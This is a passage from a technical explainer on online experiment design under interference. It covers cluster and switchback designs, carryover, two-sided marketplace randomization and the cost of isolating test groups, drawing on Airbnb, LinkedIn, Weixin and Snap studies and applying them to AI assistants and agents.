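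The standard errors also show how much precision clustering loses in a real test. The cluster arm had three times as many listings, but its estimate was barely more precise, which implies a design effect between 2 and 3.

The experiment's 2020 preprint, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues), reported a larger figure, 32.6%, which Johari and colleagues cite as "almost a third". Its average covered 4.6 million listings, including newer ones whose fees never changed. The 2025 version keeps only the 2.6 million long-standing listings whose fees changed. The reported gap between the designs stayed almost the same, at 0.067 bookings in the preprint and 0.068 in the 2025 version, but the effect it is divided by grew from 0.207 to 0.345, so the percentage fell. The newer figure is the appropriate one for the effect on listings whose fees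 changed.

Both figures are lower bounds on the interference, because guests also compare listings from different clusters. The cluster estimate therefore still contains some of the same error, and the gap measures only the part that clustering removed. In the worked example, the gap is 1.4 and the full error is 2. Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering can't increase the bias, even with badly drawn clusters, if effects add up linearly and the change pushes demand for all treated sellers in the same direction. The proof doesn't cover a change that helps some sellers and hurts others. The bound also applies only to bias, not noise, and the margin of error still allows a figure as low as 11%.

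Interference seemed worse where listings outnumbered guests (29%) than where guests outnumbered listings (12%), and better clusters seemed to remove more of it (26% versus 15%). Both patterns make sense, but neither difference was statistically significant, even with 2.6 million listings.

### When only some people use the change

A second Airbnb experiment, run the previous autumn, was much harder to interpret. It changed the prices that software suggested to hosts. Many hosts ignore these suggestions, and others accept them only within limits they have set. The analysis still had to include all 4.6 million listings, because the hosts who follow the suggestions aren't a random sample.

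The individually randomized estimate was a loss of 0.106 bookings per listing, and the cluster estimate was a loss of 0.051. Interference accounted for an estimated 54% of the first figure, but the margin of error was 65 percentage points, so it could have accounted for anything from none of the loss to all of it. The smallest amount of interference the test could reliably detect was 0.114 bookings, which is larger than the entire 0.106 loss. Holtz and colleagues estimate in their 2020 preprint that the test needed about 3.45 times as many listings.

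Many changes to an AI's behaviour will resemble the price suggestions more than the fee. If a chatbot becomes more careful about medication, most users in a treated cluster will never ask a question that the change affects, so the average effect across the cluster will be tiny.

As a partial remedy, Karrer and colleagues log when the software looks up a user's version, and analyse only those users. For the chatbot, these are the people who asked about medication. But if one person's helpful answer leads a friend to ask too, the new version changes who appears in the analysis. A friend may also benefit without asking, and the analysis would then miss part of the effect. Karrer and colleagues therefore first check whether treated and control clusters have the same number of logged users.

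### Leaks, awkward clusters and changing graphs

LinkedIn's software builds clusters around one side of a market, such as people who post jobs, and where possible gives the job seekers who deal with a poster the same version. In Su and Yan's LinkedIn data, 15.25% of the average poster's contact, weighted by volume, still came from seekers with the opposite version. This is close to the share in the worked example, where 15% of a treated user's contacts have the old ranking.

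Discarding the leakiest clusters works badly. When Su and Yan tried it on LinkedIn's feed, they lost 85% of the creators but reduced the leak only from 30% to 28.7%, because the viewers of the discarded creators still watched the creators who remained. Removing the worst few creators at a time and reassigning their viewers worked better. After five rounds, the leak was 17.5% and 83% of the creators were still in the test.

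Su and Yan also correct for the remaining leak. In their setting, the new version reaches job posters only through seekers, so a leak of 15.25% in both groups shrinks the measured effect to about 70% of its true size. Dividing the measured effect by 0.70 corrects for this, assuming that effects add up and spread only one step.

The same division would give the wrong answer in the worked example, turning 4.4 into 6.3, because the leak there weakens only the spillover, not the effect of a user's own ranking. If both designs run side by side, the analyst can divide just the gap between their estimates, 1.4, by 0.70 to get 2, then add the individually randomized estimate of 3 to get the correct 5.

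Clusters also go out of date. In the job market, the leak grew from 15.25% to 18.8% within 14 days. Grouping posters who shared many seekers cut the starting leak to 6.65%, but it still rose to 8.45%. These changes are small over two weeks, and they would matter more in a test that waits months for people's habits to settle. Karrer and colleagues explain that Facebook must stop every experiment using its clusters before it can redraw them, because otherwise people would switch versions partway through.

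Clusters that are better separated may also be less representative of the whole population. LinkedIn's method drops the creators with the largest audiences, because no cluster can contain them. Su and Yan reweight the remaining creators to match the whole population on features such as activity and audience size. But reweighting can't show how a celebrity with millions of followers would respond if no such creator took part.

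### Trials of chatbots

A search found no published trials that gave whole groups of people different versions of a chatbot's behaviour, though it did not cover trials of AI tutors that randomize school classes. Some trials have randomized individuals where they could have randomized groups. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments in Reddit communities. Participants who chatted later behaved no differently, on any measure used, from those who did not. Assigning whole communities could have shown whether calmer members calm the others, but because the chats had no measurable effect on the people who took part in them, there was probably little effect to spread to other members.

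*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, treating each physician's patients as a cluster. The researchers first randomized physicians into two groups. In one group, a random half of each physician's patients could consult a chatbot before the visit, and in the other, none could.

The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Among patients of the same physician, those offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (baseline 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (baseline 23%). Patients without access had the same outcomes whether or not their physician was seeing patients who had it. Chen and colleagues conclude that physicians did not change their habits in response, at least at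 this level of exposure.

That level was low because only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so about one in twelve of a physician's patients arrived having consulted it. The trial also compared having a chatbot with not having one, whereas a test of the chatbot's behaviour would give all the patients of some physicians the cautious version and all the patients of others a version more willing to recommend medicines. Most of those patients would have to use the chatbot before physicians had much reason to prescribe differently.

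## Switching everyone back and forth over time

Assigning whole groups together does not remove spillover that reaches every user equally, as in the original worked example. A switchback avoids this problem by running only one version at a time. The company gives the whole market the new version for a while, then the old one, and compares the periods. In that example, users average 5 harmful exposures a week with the new ranking on for everyone and 10 with it off, so the full effect of launch is a reduction of 5 a week.

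The same design works when users compete for a limited supply. If every diner in Leeds has the faster booking agent one week and the slower one the next, restaurants fill about the same number of tables in both weeks, which correctly shows that the faster agent creates no new tables.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces switchback experiments to studies from 1938 and 1941 that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Cows differ so much in milk yield that comparing a cow with itself on different diets is more precise than comparing it with another cow. Ride-hailing and delivery companies now use the same method on cities, alternating treatments within a city and comparing the city with itself.

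In a standard switchback, the company divides time into blocks before the test starts and tosses a coin to choose the version for each one. Neighbouring blocks can therefore get the same version. Alternating versions would be simpler, but switching every week could line up with fortnightly paydays, and the analyst would then mistake payday spending for an effect of the change.

Switching everyone together makes the sample very small. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing test with 20,000 requests in 20 blocks. The test has only 20 independent assignments, and more riders per block would not add any.

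### Carryover

After a switch, the software changes at once but the market takes time to adjust, so the earlier version can still affect outcomes in the later period. This influence is called carryover. Hu and Wager describe a ride-hailing platform that compares two ways of matching drivers to riders. The old rule always sends the nearest driver, while the new one keeps drivers in reserve where demand is expected. When the platform switches back to the old rule, drivers are still well placed, so the old rule does unusually well for a while. The new rule, in turn, starts with drivers whom the old rule has left badly placed. A simple comparison of the periods could therefore severely understate the new rule's benefit.

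Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, measure carryover by its order, $m$. If $W_t$ is the version running in period $t$, carryover has order $m$ when the outcome $Y_t$ depends only on

$$W_{t-m}, \dots, W_{t-1}, W_t,$$

and nothing earlier matters. Bojinov and colleagues report that the effect of surge pricing typically wears off within an hour or two, so with hourly periods $m$ would be 1 or 2.

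If people know the schedule, an upcoming block can also affect their behaviour in the current one. A rider who hears that fares will fall in the next block may turn down a ride now. Similarly, users who learned that the more capable assistant returns on Monday could save their hard tasks for it, and the test would overstate its benefit. Keeping the schedule secret usually prevents this anticipation, and Liu and Zhong provide a test for it.

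### The best design for the worst case

To estimate the launch effect, Bojinov and colleagues use only the periods whose outcomes could have come from a world with a single version. Period $t$ counts if the same version ran in that period and in the $m$ periods before it. Since some periods are more likely than others to pass this check, the analyst divides each outcome by the probability of its run. With $T$ periods in total, the estimate is

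$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{new version throughout } t-m,\dots,t\}}{\Pr(\text{new throughout})} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{old version throughout}\}}{\Pr(\text{old throughout})}\right].$$

The estimate is correct on average if the test assumes the right carryover order, meaning the number of earlier periods that can still affect the current one. Its precision depends on when coin tosses decide which version everyone gets. Frequent tosses leave few usable periods because they break up the runs of a single version that the estimate needs, while rare tosses leave few independent assignments.

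Bojinov and colleagues choose the timing that makes the estimate vary least in the worst case, assuming only that outcomes stay within some limit. The worst case is when all outcomes sit at the limit and the versions don't differ. The estimate multiplies raw outcomes by weights, so large outcomes make it vary even when the change has no effect. To do best in this case, the company should toss a fair coin every $m$ periods, except that the first and last blocks should last $2m$ periods.

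With 12 periods and carryover of order 2, the tosses come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9:

| Periods | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version set by | Coin 1 | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 | Coin 4 |
| Coins that must match | Not used | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Weight if they match | – | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Twelve periods are far too few in practice. Suppose users average 5 harmful exposures under the new ranking and 10 under the old, with no noise. If all four coins come up "new", which happens one time in 16, the estimate is $(8 \times 5 + 24 \times 5)/10 = +16$, although the true effect is −5. The estimates average −5 over all 16 possible sequences, but a company runs only one. Liu and Zhong suggest removing predictable variation, such as the season, before the analysis, which can make the estimate vary much less.

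The exact timing of switches matters less than getting the block length roughly right. Bojinov and colleagues simulated tests of 120 periods with carryover lasting two periods. Tossing a coin every period gave a mean squared error 28–32% larger than the optimal design, but tossing it once every three periods gave an error only 1–2% larger.

Guessing the order too low is worse than guessing it too high. In simulations with a true effect of 3 and a true order of 2, designs that assumed an order of 1 gave an average estimate of about 2. Designs that assumed an order of 3 gave an average estimate of 3, though with a variance about 50% higher.

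### Finding out how long carryover lasts

Bojinov and colleagues also estimate the order from data. The company runs two comparable experiments, in separate markets or in well-separated stretches of time. It designs one for a short order $p_1$ and the other for a longer order $p_2$. If carryover really lasts no more than $p_1$ periods, both experiments estimate the same effect, and their results should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

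$$z = \frac{|\hat\tau_{p_1} - \hat\tau_{p_2}|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{p_1} + \hat\sigma^2_{p_2}}},$$

where each $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimated variance. A large value means that carryover outlasts $p_1$.

Identifying the order of the carryover takes a lot of data. In simulations where the true order was 2, a run of 120 periods gave a p-value of 0.35 for the hypothesis that the order was 1 or less, and a run of 2,010 periods gave 0.037. Bojinov and colleagues recommend a test more than 100 times as long as the carryover. That is more than four days if carryover lasts an hour, and more than eight years if it lasts a month.

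Liu and Zhong need only one experiment. They skip the first $m$ periods of a stretch of time and check whether the remaining outcomes are related to the version that ran just before the stretch began. If they are, carryover lasts longer than $m$ periods. The analyst tries increasing values of $m$ until the test stops rejecting. The rejected values give a lower bound on the duration of carryover, but the first value that isn't rejected is not an estimate of it, since the test may have been too weak to reject that value. Liu and Zhong therefore advise choosing the $m$ for the main analysis in advance.

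Long carryover can leave even a large experiment with too little usable data. The paper's test for the launch effect needs at least five usable stretches to reach 5% significance. With only four, the most extreme result still has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring by luck, the same as four fair coins all landing heads. One of the paper's simulated designs had 300 blocks of 1,000 ride requests and allowed for a carryover of 5,000 requests, so a stretch was usable only if all six of its blocks had the same version. Each of the 50 stretches had a 1 in 32 chance of qualifying, which gives an expected 1.56 usable stretches.

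### Dropping the days after a switch

Carryover that fades gradually has no exact order, because it never quite reaches zero. Hu and Wager study carryover that shrinks by a constant proportion in each period. They propose leaving out the data from a burn-in period after each block boundary. Without a burn-in, the error of a standard switchback shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the cube root of the test's length, so halving the error takes a test at least eight times as long. With a well-chosen burn-in and a stable effect, it takes a test a little over four times as long.

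Suppose a company tests a new booking agent across a whole country for 26 weeks and runs the new version in 13 of them, chosen at random. Carryover has a half-life of one day, so half of the old version's influence remains a day after a switch, a quarter after two days and 12.5% after three. If the analyst drops the first three days of each week, at most 12.5% of the old version's influence remains in the data, and the average over the other four days is about 4%. The table is based on the assumption that the new version's effect builds up as fast as the old one's fades.

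| Design over 26 weeks | Assignments | Share of the launch effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Daily blocks, nothing dropped | 182 | 28% |
| Weekly blocks, nothing dropped | 26 | 80% |
| Weekly blocks, first three days dropped | 26 | 96% |

Daily blocks give seven times as many assignments but miss most of the effect. Weekly blocks with a burn-in have little bias left, so the main worry becomes noise. If the four-day averages vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of the difference is

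$$2\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{13} + \tfrac{1}{13}} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The smallest effect the test would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.2%. A large company would welcome a 1% rise in completed bookings, but half a year of switching would probably miss it. Halving the detectable effect to 1.1% would take two years of switching.

The burn-in can also skew the estimate. If every block starts on a Monday, the analyst drops every Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and measures the effect only from Thursday to Sunday, when people book restaurants differently. Hu and Wager correct for this by using the blocks where the version didn't change from the previous block. Those blocks need no burn-in, so the analyst can keep their early days and give them about double weight to make up for the days dropped from other blocks.

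A company that has run many tests can use them to choose a block length. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses a ride-sharing platform's past tests to estimate how effects build up over time, then tries candidate schedules on synthetic experiments. Once balancing had reduced the noise, carryover bias became the larger problem, and less frequent switching worked better.

### Switching many markets at once

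The company can get more than 26 assignments by switching several markets on different schedules. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design of this kind for online shops, which switches individual items on sale. The same fraction of items has the new version at every point in time, and every item has it for the same number of periods. If the company applied this design to cities, a national holiday would affect both versions about equally, so its effect would largely cancel out. In simulations and on real shopping data, the balanced design gave more precise estimates than either randomizing items once or switching each item independently.

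All of these results assume that the version assigned to one item does not affect another item's outcome. That is reasonable for restaurant bookings in Leeds and Bristol, but not for two brands of water bottle or for two cities whose residents read the same feed.

*Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (Jia, Kallus and Yu, 2023) combines switchbacks with clusters for cases where influence crosses both space and time. The design randomizes each region independently in each block of time, much as the delivery company DoorDash randomizes promotions by region and hour. If carryover fades quickly and the regions are fairly separate, the gains in precision from the two kinds of randomization multiply. If the network is too dense to divide, a company should put everyone in one group and rely on switching. If carryover fades too slowly, it should keep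 the groups and switch rarely or never.

Clusters of users go out of date during a test. In the 2025 design by Jia and colleagues, the company redraws them at the start of each time block, and each user keeps one version until the block ends. Redrawing would interrupt an ordinary cluster test, but users in a switchback change versions anyway. The proof requires the network to change independently of the versions people receive. A new recommender would often break this condition because it can change who sees whom.

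In *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects*, Yu, Ma and Liu (2025) vary the share of users who get the new version instead of switching everyone between versions. At each decision point, the company randomly picks one of two shares, such as 10% or 50%, and assigns individual users at that share until the next decision point. The analyst can then separate the effect of a user's own version from the spillover, as in designs that vary the share between regions, but without needing separate regions. Returning to each share many times in random order also makes drift in behaviour much less of a threat than running each share once. If the higher share is 50%, the company still has to extrapolate to estimate the effect of giving everyone the new version.

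### Which changes to an AI suit a switchback

Switchbacks probably work best for changes that affect shared computing capacity. Suppose a new version thinks longer before it answers and uses more computing power. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups wait in the same queue, so the extra delay slows control users too and the comparison misses part of it. When everyone switches together, the queue settles within minutes or hours. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends switchbacks for the same problem in internet traffic, using nearly all the traffic on a few congested links. A company could do this in one data centre before risking slower service everywhere. Switchbacks also suit changes to prices and booking rules for AI agents, provided the market clears quickly.

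A search of research papers found no published switchback on an AI assistant, though it did not cover news or company blogs. Some published trials look like good candidates for one. In a four-week test described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave a generative AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service workers, chosen at random. Customers reached both groups through the same matching system, so if the assistant made workers faster, it could also have shortened the queue for everybody. Any such effect would have been small during the test, because the treated workers were only about 8% of the platform's official staff, but Alibaba gave the assistant to all official staff the day after the test ended. Switching whole teams on and off the assistant by the day could have measured the effect on the queue. Alibaba's later trial of a more autonomous system, reported in *Agentic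 AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), also randomized individual workers. A switchback would have its own problem in both cases, because workers may keep using what they learned from the AI after it is gone.

An AI sales agent for online shops seems better suited to switching. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a test on 100 sites over 153 days that randomized individual visitors. If the agent helps one visitor book the last appointment, a visitor in the control group can't book it. Switching each site weekly would have given about 2,100 site-weeks to assign, and most visitors have little past experience with a shop's chatbot that could carry over.

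A conversation with a general assistant can continue across a switch, so the new version may be responding to text the old version wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last, for every pairing of nine models. On a benchmark of instructions that accumulate over three turns, GPT-5-nano succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when it continued a conversation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it had written the earlier turns itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano than after its own turns. Only a quarter of the pairings differed significantly from the baseline, in which the same model wrote every turn, and two versions of one model may well be more alike than these models were. But the old version's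 text clearly can improve or worsen the new version's performance. The company could count only conversations that start after the burn-in, but this would leave out the long-running ones where a change in behaviour may matter most.

Stored memory is harder to deal with. If the new version saves notes about a user, the old version reads them the following week. The company could keep a separate memory for each version, but the assistant would then seem to forget last week's conversations. Attachment to a chatbot and the effects of data used in retraining can last even longer.

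The 26-week test greatly underestimates the launch effect when carryover is slow. If users take two weeks to lose half of a habit, such as trusting the assistant without checking its answers, weekly blocks with a three-day burn-in measure only about 22% of the effect. Longer blocks would help, but *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that a switchback becomes very inefficient when an effect takes a week or more to show, and that a long test assumes the market stays much the same throughout. That assumption is a problem for a year-long test of an AI product, since few such products stay the same for that long.

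Switching is also a poor way to test changes in an assistant's manner because the switching itself can affect users. Riders may not notice a different matching rule, but people would probably notice an assistant that flatters them one week and criticizes their work the next. Some would complain or leave because the assistant kept changing, which it wouldn't do after a launch. To find out how less flattery affects people, a company should keep each user on one version for months.

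## Randomizing both users and suppliers

A company that can't divide its market into clusters or switch everyone at once may still be able to randomize either side of the market (guests or hosts, for example) or both. Which it chooses can change the experiment's result.

Suppose a lodging site tests a badge that makes listings more appealing. With customer randomization, half the customers see the badge on every listing and the other half see it on none. With listing randomization, half the listings carry the badge, and every customer can see it.

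### Four listings and twelve customers

Suppose each customer either books one of four listings or leaves, choosing each option with probability proportional to its appeal. A listing has an appeal of 1 without a badge and 2 with one, and leaving has an appeal of 4. Twelve customers arrive far enough apart that all four listings are free each time. Without badges, each customer books with probability 4/(4 + 4), or one half, which gives 6 bookings on average. With badges on every listing, the probability is 8/(8 + 4), or two thirds, which gives 8, so launching the badge adds 2 bookings on average.

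Randomizing by customer gives the correct result here. The six customers who see badges make 4 bookings and the other six make 3. Doubling both numbers to cover all twelve customers gives 8 bookings with badges and 6 without.

Listing randomization overestimates the badge's effect because the badged listings take some of their bookings from the unbadged ones. With badges on two of the four listings, each customer weighs an appeal of 4 for the badged pair, 2 for the unbadged pair and 4 for leaving. Of the twelve customers, 40% book the badged pair, which gives it 4.8 bookings, while the unbadged pair gets 2.4. Doubling the difference of 2.4 to cover all four listings makes the badge seem to add 4.8 bookings.

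Now suppose that hundreds of customers want the same four listings, which become free one at a time. Someone soon books each listing with or without badges, so the true effect is zero. Listing randomization correctly gives an estimate of zero, because the two listings with badges and the two without all fill up. But a customer who sees the badge books the free listing with probability 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3, while a customer who doesn't see it books with probability 1/5. Treated customers therefore get five of every eight bookings, or 2.5 of the four, against 1.5 for control customers. Scaled up to all customers, that difference gives customer randomization an estimated gain of 2 bookings.

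| Effect of the badge on bookings | True effect | Customer randomization | Listing randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers, plenty of free listings | +2 | +2 | +4.8 |
| Many customers, few free listings | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Johari and colleagues prove the general result in a model where customers arrive over time and a booked listing stays unavailable until the stay ends. The error of each design depends on market balance, the rate at which customers arrive divided by the rate at which booked listings become free. As this ratio approaches zero, the error of customer randomization disappears and that of listing randomization remains. As the ratio grows without limit, the reverse happens, but the true effect also shrinks to zero, so the error of listing randomization can stay large as a percentage of it.

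For a change that makes every listing more appealing, the wrong design overstates the benefit at each extreme. In Johari and colleagues' simulations, both designs also overstated it between the extremes. The estimate from either design can then serve as an upper limit on the benefit.

A restaurant-booking agent may find plenty of free tables on a Tuesday and very few on a Saturday. Because the agent works for diners, the company can randomize only diners, so its test would be roughly accurate for Tuesdays but would overestimate the benefit of a change on Saturdays. A video feed is more like the Tuesday restaurant, since viewers have limited time and one person watching a video doesn't stop others from watching it.

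### Assigning both sides at once

Two-sided randomization assigns customers and listings separately, and shows the badge only when a treated customer looks at a treated listing. With plenty of free listings and half of each side treated, the twelve customers make these bookings:

| | Two treated listings | Two control listings |
|---|---|---|
| Six treated customers | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Six control customers | 1.5 | 1.5 |

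Three of the four cells contain no badges. Without interference they would have the same average, but treated customers average only 1.2 bookings at the control listings because the badged listings draw them away. In *Multiple Randomization Designs*, Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024) use comparisons like this to detect and measure spillovers. They assume that the outcome for a customer and a seller depends only on whether that pair is treated and on the share of each one's pairs that are treated.

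The simplest estimate of the launch effect scales up the badged cell and compares it with the other three. Here that gives 2.4/0.25 − 4.2/0.75 = 4, which is twice the true effect. Johari and colleagues reduce this error by changing the treatment shares with market balance. If $r$ is the balance ratio, and the shares would otherwise be one half, they treat

$$a_C = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-r} \text{ of customers} \quad\text{and}\quad a_L = \tfrac12\left(1 + e^{-r}\right) \text{ of listings.}$$

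The test turns into customer randomization when customers are scarce, because nearly every listing gets the badge, and into listing randomization when listings are scarce, because nearly every customer is treated. The estimate is therefore accurate at both extremes. At $r = 1$, the formulas give treatment shares of 82% for customers and 68% for listings.

In a balanced market, the simple estimate still has a large error. Johari and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting multiples of the gaps between the unbadged cells, such as 1.5 − 1.2. In their simulations, the stronger version of this correction had much less bias than either one-sided test under several market conditions, but it had the highest variance of the five estimators they compared. It did better than cluster randomization when customers were happy with several kinds of listing, and worse when each customer strongly preferred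 one kind.

Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026) propose a newer way to combine the four cells in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*. They prove that, for small positive effects in the same market model, their estimate is too low and the simple estimate is too high, so the true effect lies between them. When half the listings are treated, their estimate is closer to the true effect if leaving without booking is at most about twice as attractive as the platform's listings.

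A similar design would suit AI agents that bargain for both buyers and sellers. The company could assign versions separately to buyers' agents and sellers' agents and see how each pairing performs. The pairings would still compete in one market, so comparing deals between two new-version agents with deals between two old-version agents would need the same kind of correction.

### The side matters more than the share

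Some changes can be randomized only by customer or only by listing. Johari and colleagues note that a new ranking rule rearranges many listings at once, so it is easier to randomize by customer. Price tests may have to randomize by listing, as Amazon's do.

A company that can choose which side to randomize loses little precision by picking the less biased one, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues' *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021). In their model, each customer notices a few listings and applies to one at random, and each listing accepts one applicant at random. They simulated a change that raised the share of listings booked from 20% to 22% when customers and listings were equal in number. Randomizing customers and randomizing listings had similar variance when listings outnumbered customers. When customers outnumbered listings, randomizing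 listings had both less bias and less variance.

An even split between treatment and control usually gives the most precise estimate, but the bias is often smallest when nearly everyone or nearly no one is treated. If a change makes customers consider every listing more often, the bias of customer randomization falls as the treated share rises. If it makes them consider every listing less often, as a demotion might, the bias falls as the treated share shrinks, so the small shares that cautious companies prefer also reduce bias a little.

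Changing the share of customers treated reduces the bias only slightly in this example. With equal numbers of customers and listings, Li and colleagues' formulas imply that customer randomization overstates the 2-point effect by about 12% when nearly every customer is treated and by 13% to 14% when almost none are. An even split is therefore a sensible default, and they found it fairly robust. A very large platform, where noise is already small, has more reason to use an uneven split.

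### Dividing the platform into separate markets

Under full isolation, treated viewers see only treated creators' content and control viewers see only control creators' content, so the two groups of creators don't compete with each other. Kwai, a short-video app with more than 10 million creators, has assigned users and creators together to test a recommender designed to serve creators as well as viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports separate measures for each side, including users' watch time and the number of creators active each day.

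In the case with plenty of free listings, isolation would give six customers the two badged listings and the other six the two unbadged ones. Treated customers would book with probability 4/(4 + 4), or 1/2, and control customers with probability 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3. Scaled up to twelve customers, these rates give 6 bookings with badges and 4 without, which is the correct gain of 2.

But both figures are 2 lower than in the full market, where they were 8 and 6, because each customer has half as many listings to choose from. The losses cancel exactly when we subtract one figure from the other, but only because of the numbers in this example. Even here, the badge seems to raise bookings by 50% (from 4 to 6), while launching it would raise them by 33% (from 6 to 8).

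### The Weixin test

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, used isolation to check an ordinary creator-side test on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. The change being tested was a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video to show. Platforms usually test such changes by randomizing creators, because creators pay for promotion and have their own budgets and exposure limits.

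For eight days from May 27, 2024, Zhan and colleagues randomly divided viewers and creators into three isolated groups of equal size, with about a million videos in total. One group had the new algorithm and another had the old one. Treated and control videos did not compete with each other in these two groups, so the difference between the groups served as a benchmark. In the third group, half the creators had the new algorithm and half had the old one, as in an ordinary test.

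In that third group, treated videos received 56% of exposures. The people who saw treated videos also differed from those who saw control videos by 7% to 9% on four viewer characteristics that predict engagement. The researchers measured three kinds of engagement, whose definitions are confidential.

| Outcome | Isolated benchmark | Ordinary comparison of creators | Model-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|
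| 1 | No clear effect | Increase | No clear effect |
| 2 | Decrease | Increase | Decrease |
| 3 | Increase | Increase | Increase |

On the second outcome, the ordinary test favoured an algorithm that made engagement worse. Both this result and the benchmark result were statistically significant.

The correction in the last column uses only data from the creator-side test. For each viewer, a neural network gives each of 15 candidate videos a baseline score $s_0$ and an uplift $s_1$ from the new algorithm. If $W_k$ is 1 for a treated video and 0 for a control video, the probability that the viewer sees video $k$ is

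$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_{0,k} + W_k s_{1,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{15} e^{s_{0,j} + W_j s_{1,j}}}.$$

Suppose only two videos compete, with equal baseline scores. If one is treated and the uplift multiplies its term by 1.27, it gets 56% of exposures. If both videos have the new algorithm, the uplift cancels and each gets half. In the same way, the model can calculate what viewers would see if every video were treated, or if none were. A second model predicts how viewers would respond, and a final step uses the random assignment to correct for small errors in both models.

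The modelling is needed because all 15 candidates are treated together on only one in 32,768 occasions, which is far too rare to rely on alone.

The agreement on all three outcomes is encouraging, though it comes from a single experiment, and each isolated group held only a third of the market. The correction also assumes that people respond to a video in the same way whichever algorithm chose it. This is reasonable for a ranking change but would be wrong for a change that added warning labels. Zhan and colleagues take the supply of videos as given, so neither estimate accounts for what creators might make after a launch.

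### What isolation costs

In *The Price of Isolation*, researchers at Snap measured the harm caused by isolation by running identical policies in every group on a large short-video platform, so any consistent difference had to come from the test's design. They restricted only exploration content, meaning new or little-seen posts the platform is still testing. The reference group contained 10% of viewers and 70% of creators.

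| Change in exploration activity relative to the reference | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Story completions | −19.0% | −41.8% |

In the 10% group, people opened almost as many stories but finished far fewer, which suggests the stories suited them less well. The ranking system didn't seem to be short of posts, since the number it scored changed by no more than about 4% in a separate test. Viewing of established content rose by 0.4%, and the losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large. But exploration content is what a company wants to measure when it tests how to treat new creators.

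### Deriving the loss

A recommender is designed to show each viewer the best available match, which is usually worse in a small pool of posts than in a large one. Suppose the probability that a random post's match quality exceeds $x$ is $x^{-a}$, for $x \ge 1$ and $a > 1$. This distribution has a heavy tail, so exceptional matches are rare but not extremely rare, and a smaller $a$ makes them more common.

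The best of $m$ independent posts is no better than $x$ only if none of them exceeds $x$:

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \left(1 - x^{-a}\right)^m.$$

Setting $x = m^{1/a}y$ turns the right-hand side into $(1 - y^{-a}/m)^m$, which approaches $e^{-y^{-a}}$ as $m$ grows. That limit doesn't depend on $m$, so the average best match grows in proportion to $m^{1/a}$. If isolation keeps a fraction $p$ of $n$ posts, the proportional loss is

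$$L(p) = 1 - \frac{(pn)^{1/a}}{n^{1/a}} = 1 - p^{1/a}.$$

The proportion a group loses doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, so a 10% group loses the same share whether the platform has a million posts or a billion.

The reference group had only 70% of creators, so the 10% group kept one seventh of the reference catalogue. Solving $1 - (1/7)^{1/a} = 0.123$ gives $a \approx 14.9$ for view time. Compared with the full catalogue, a 10% group would lose $1 - 0.1^{1/14.9}$, or about 14% of its view time. The same calculation for completions gives $a \approx 9.2$ and a loss of 22%.

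The formula is less accurate for very small groups. It predicts a 21% loss of view time in the 2% group, but the actual loss was 30%. Its prediction was closer in a second experiment, which hid a random 10% of the whole catalogue from each viewer. It predicts a 0.7% fall in view time there, and the measured fall was 1.2%, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. This result is consistent with the formula but too imprecise to confirm it.

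The data also can't establish whether match quality has a heavy tail. If the tail is lighter, the loss shrinks as the catalogue grows, though sometimes very slowly. With a lognormal distribution, one plausible alternative, a catalogue 100 times as large would reduce the loss by only about a tenth, so assuming a heavy tail instead makes little difference to planning.

### Checking the cost before the test

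*The Price of Isolation* recommends a preflight procedure. The team decides how much loss it will tolerate on each measure, then runs a short test with identical policies to estimate $a$. If the tolerable loss is $\varepsilon$, each group must contain at least

$$p = (1 - \varepsilon)^a$$

of viewers and creators. The team uses a larger group if it needs one for precision. It also counts how many posts survive the isolation filter before the system fills the gaps with weaker ones, and enlarges the groups if too few do. Throughout, it assumes the heavy-tailed formula and doesn't count on the platform's size to reduce the loss.

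| Tolerable loss | Smallest group for view time | Smallest group for completions |
|---|---|---|
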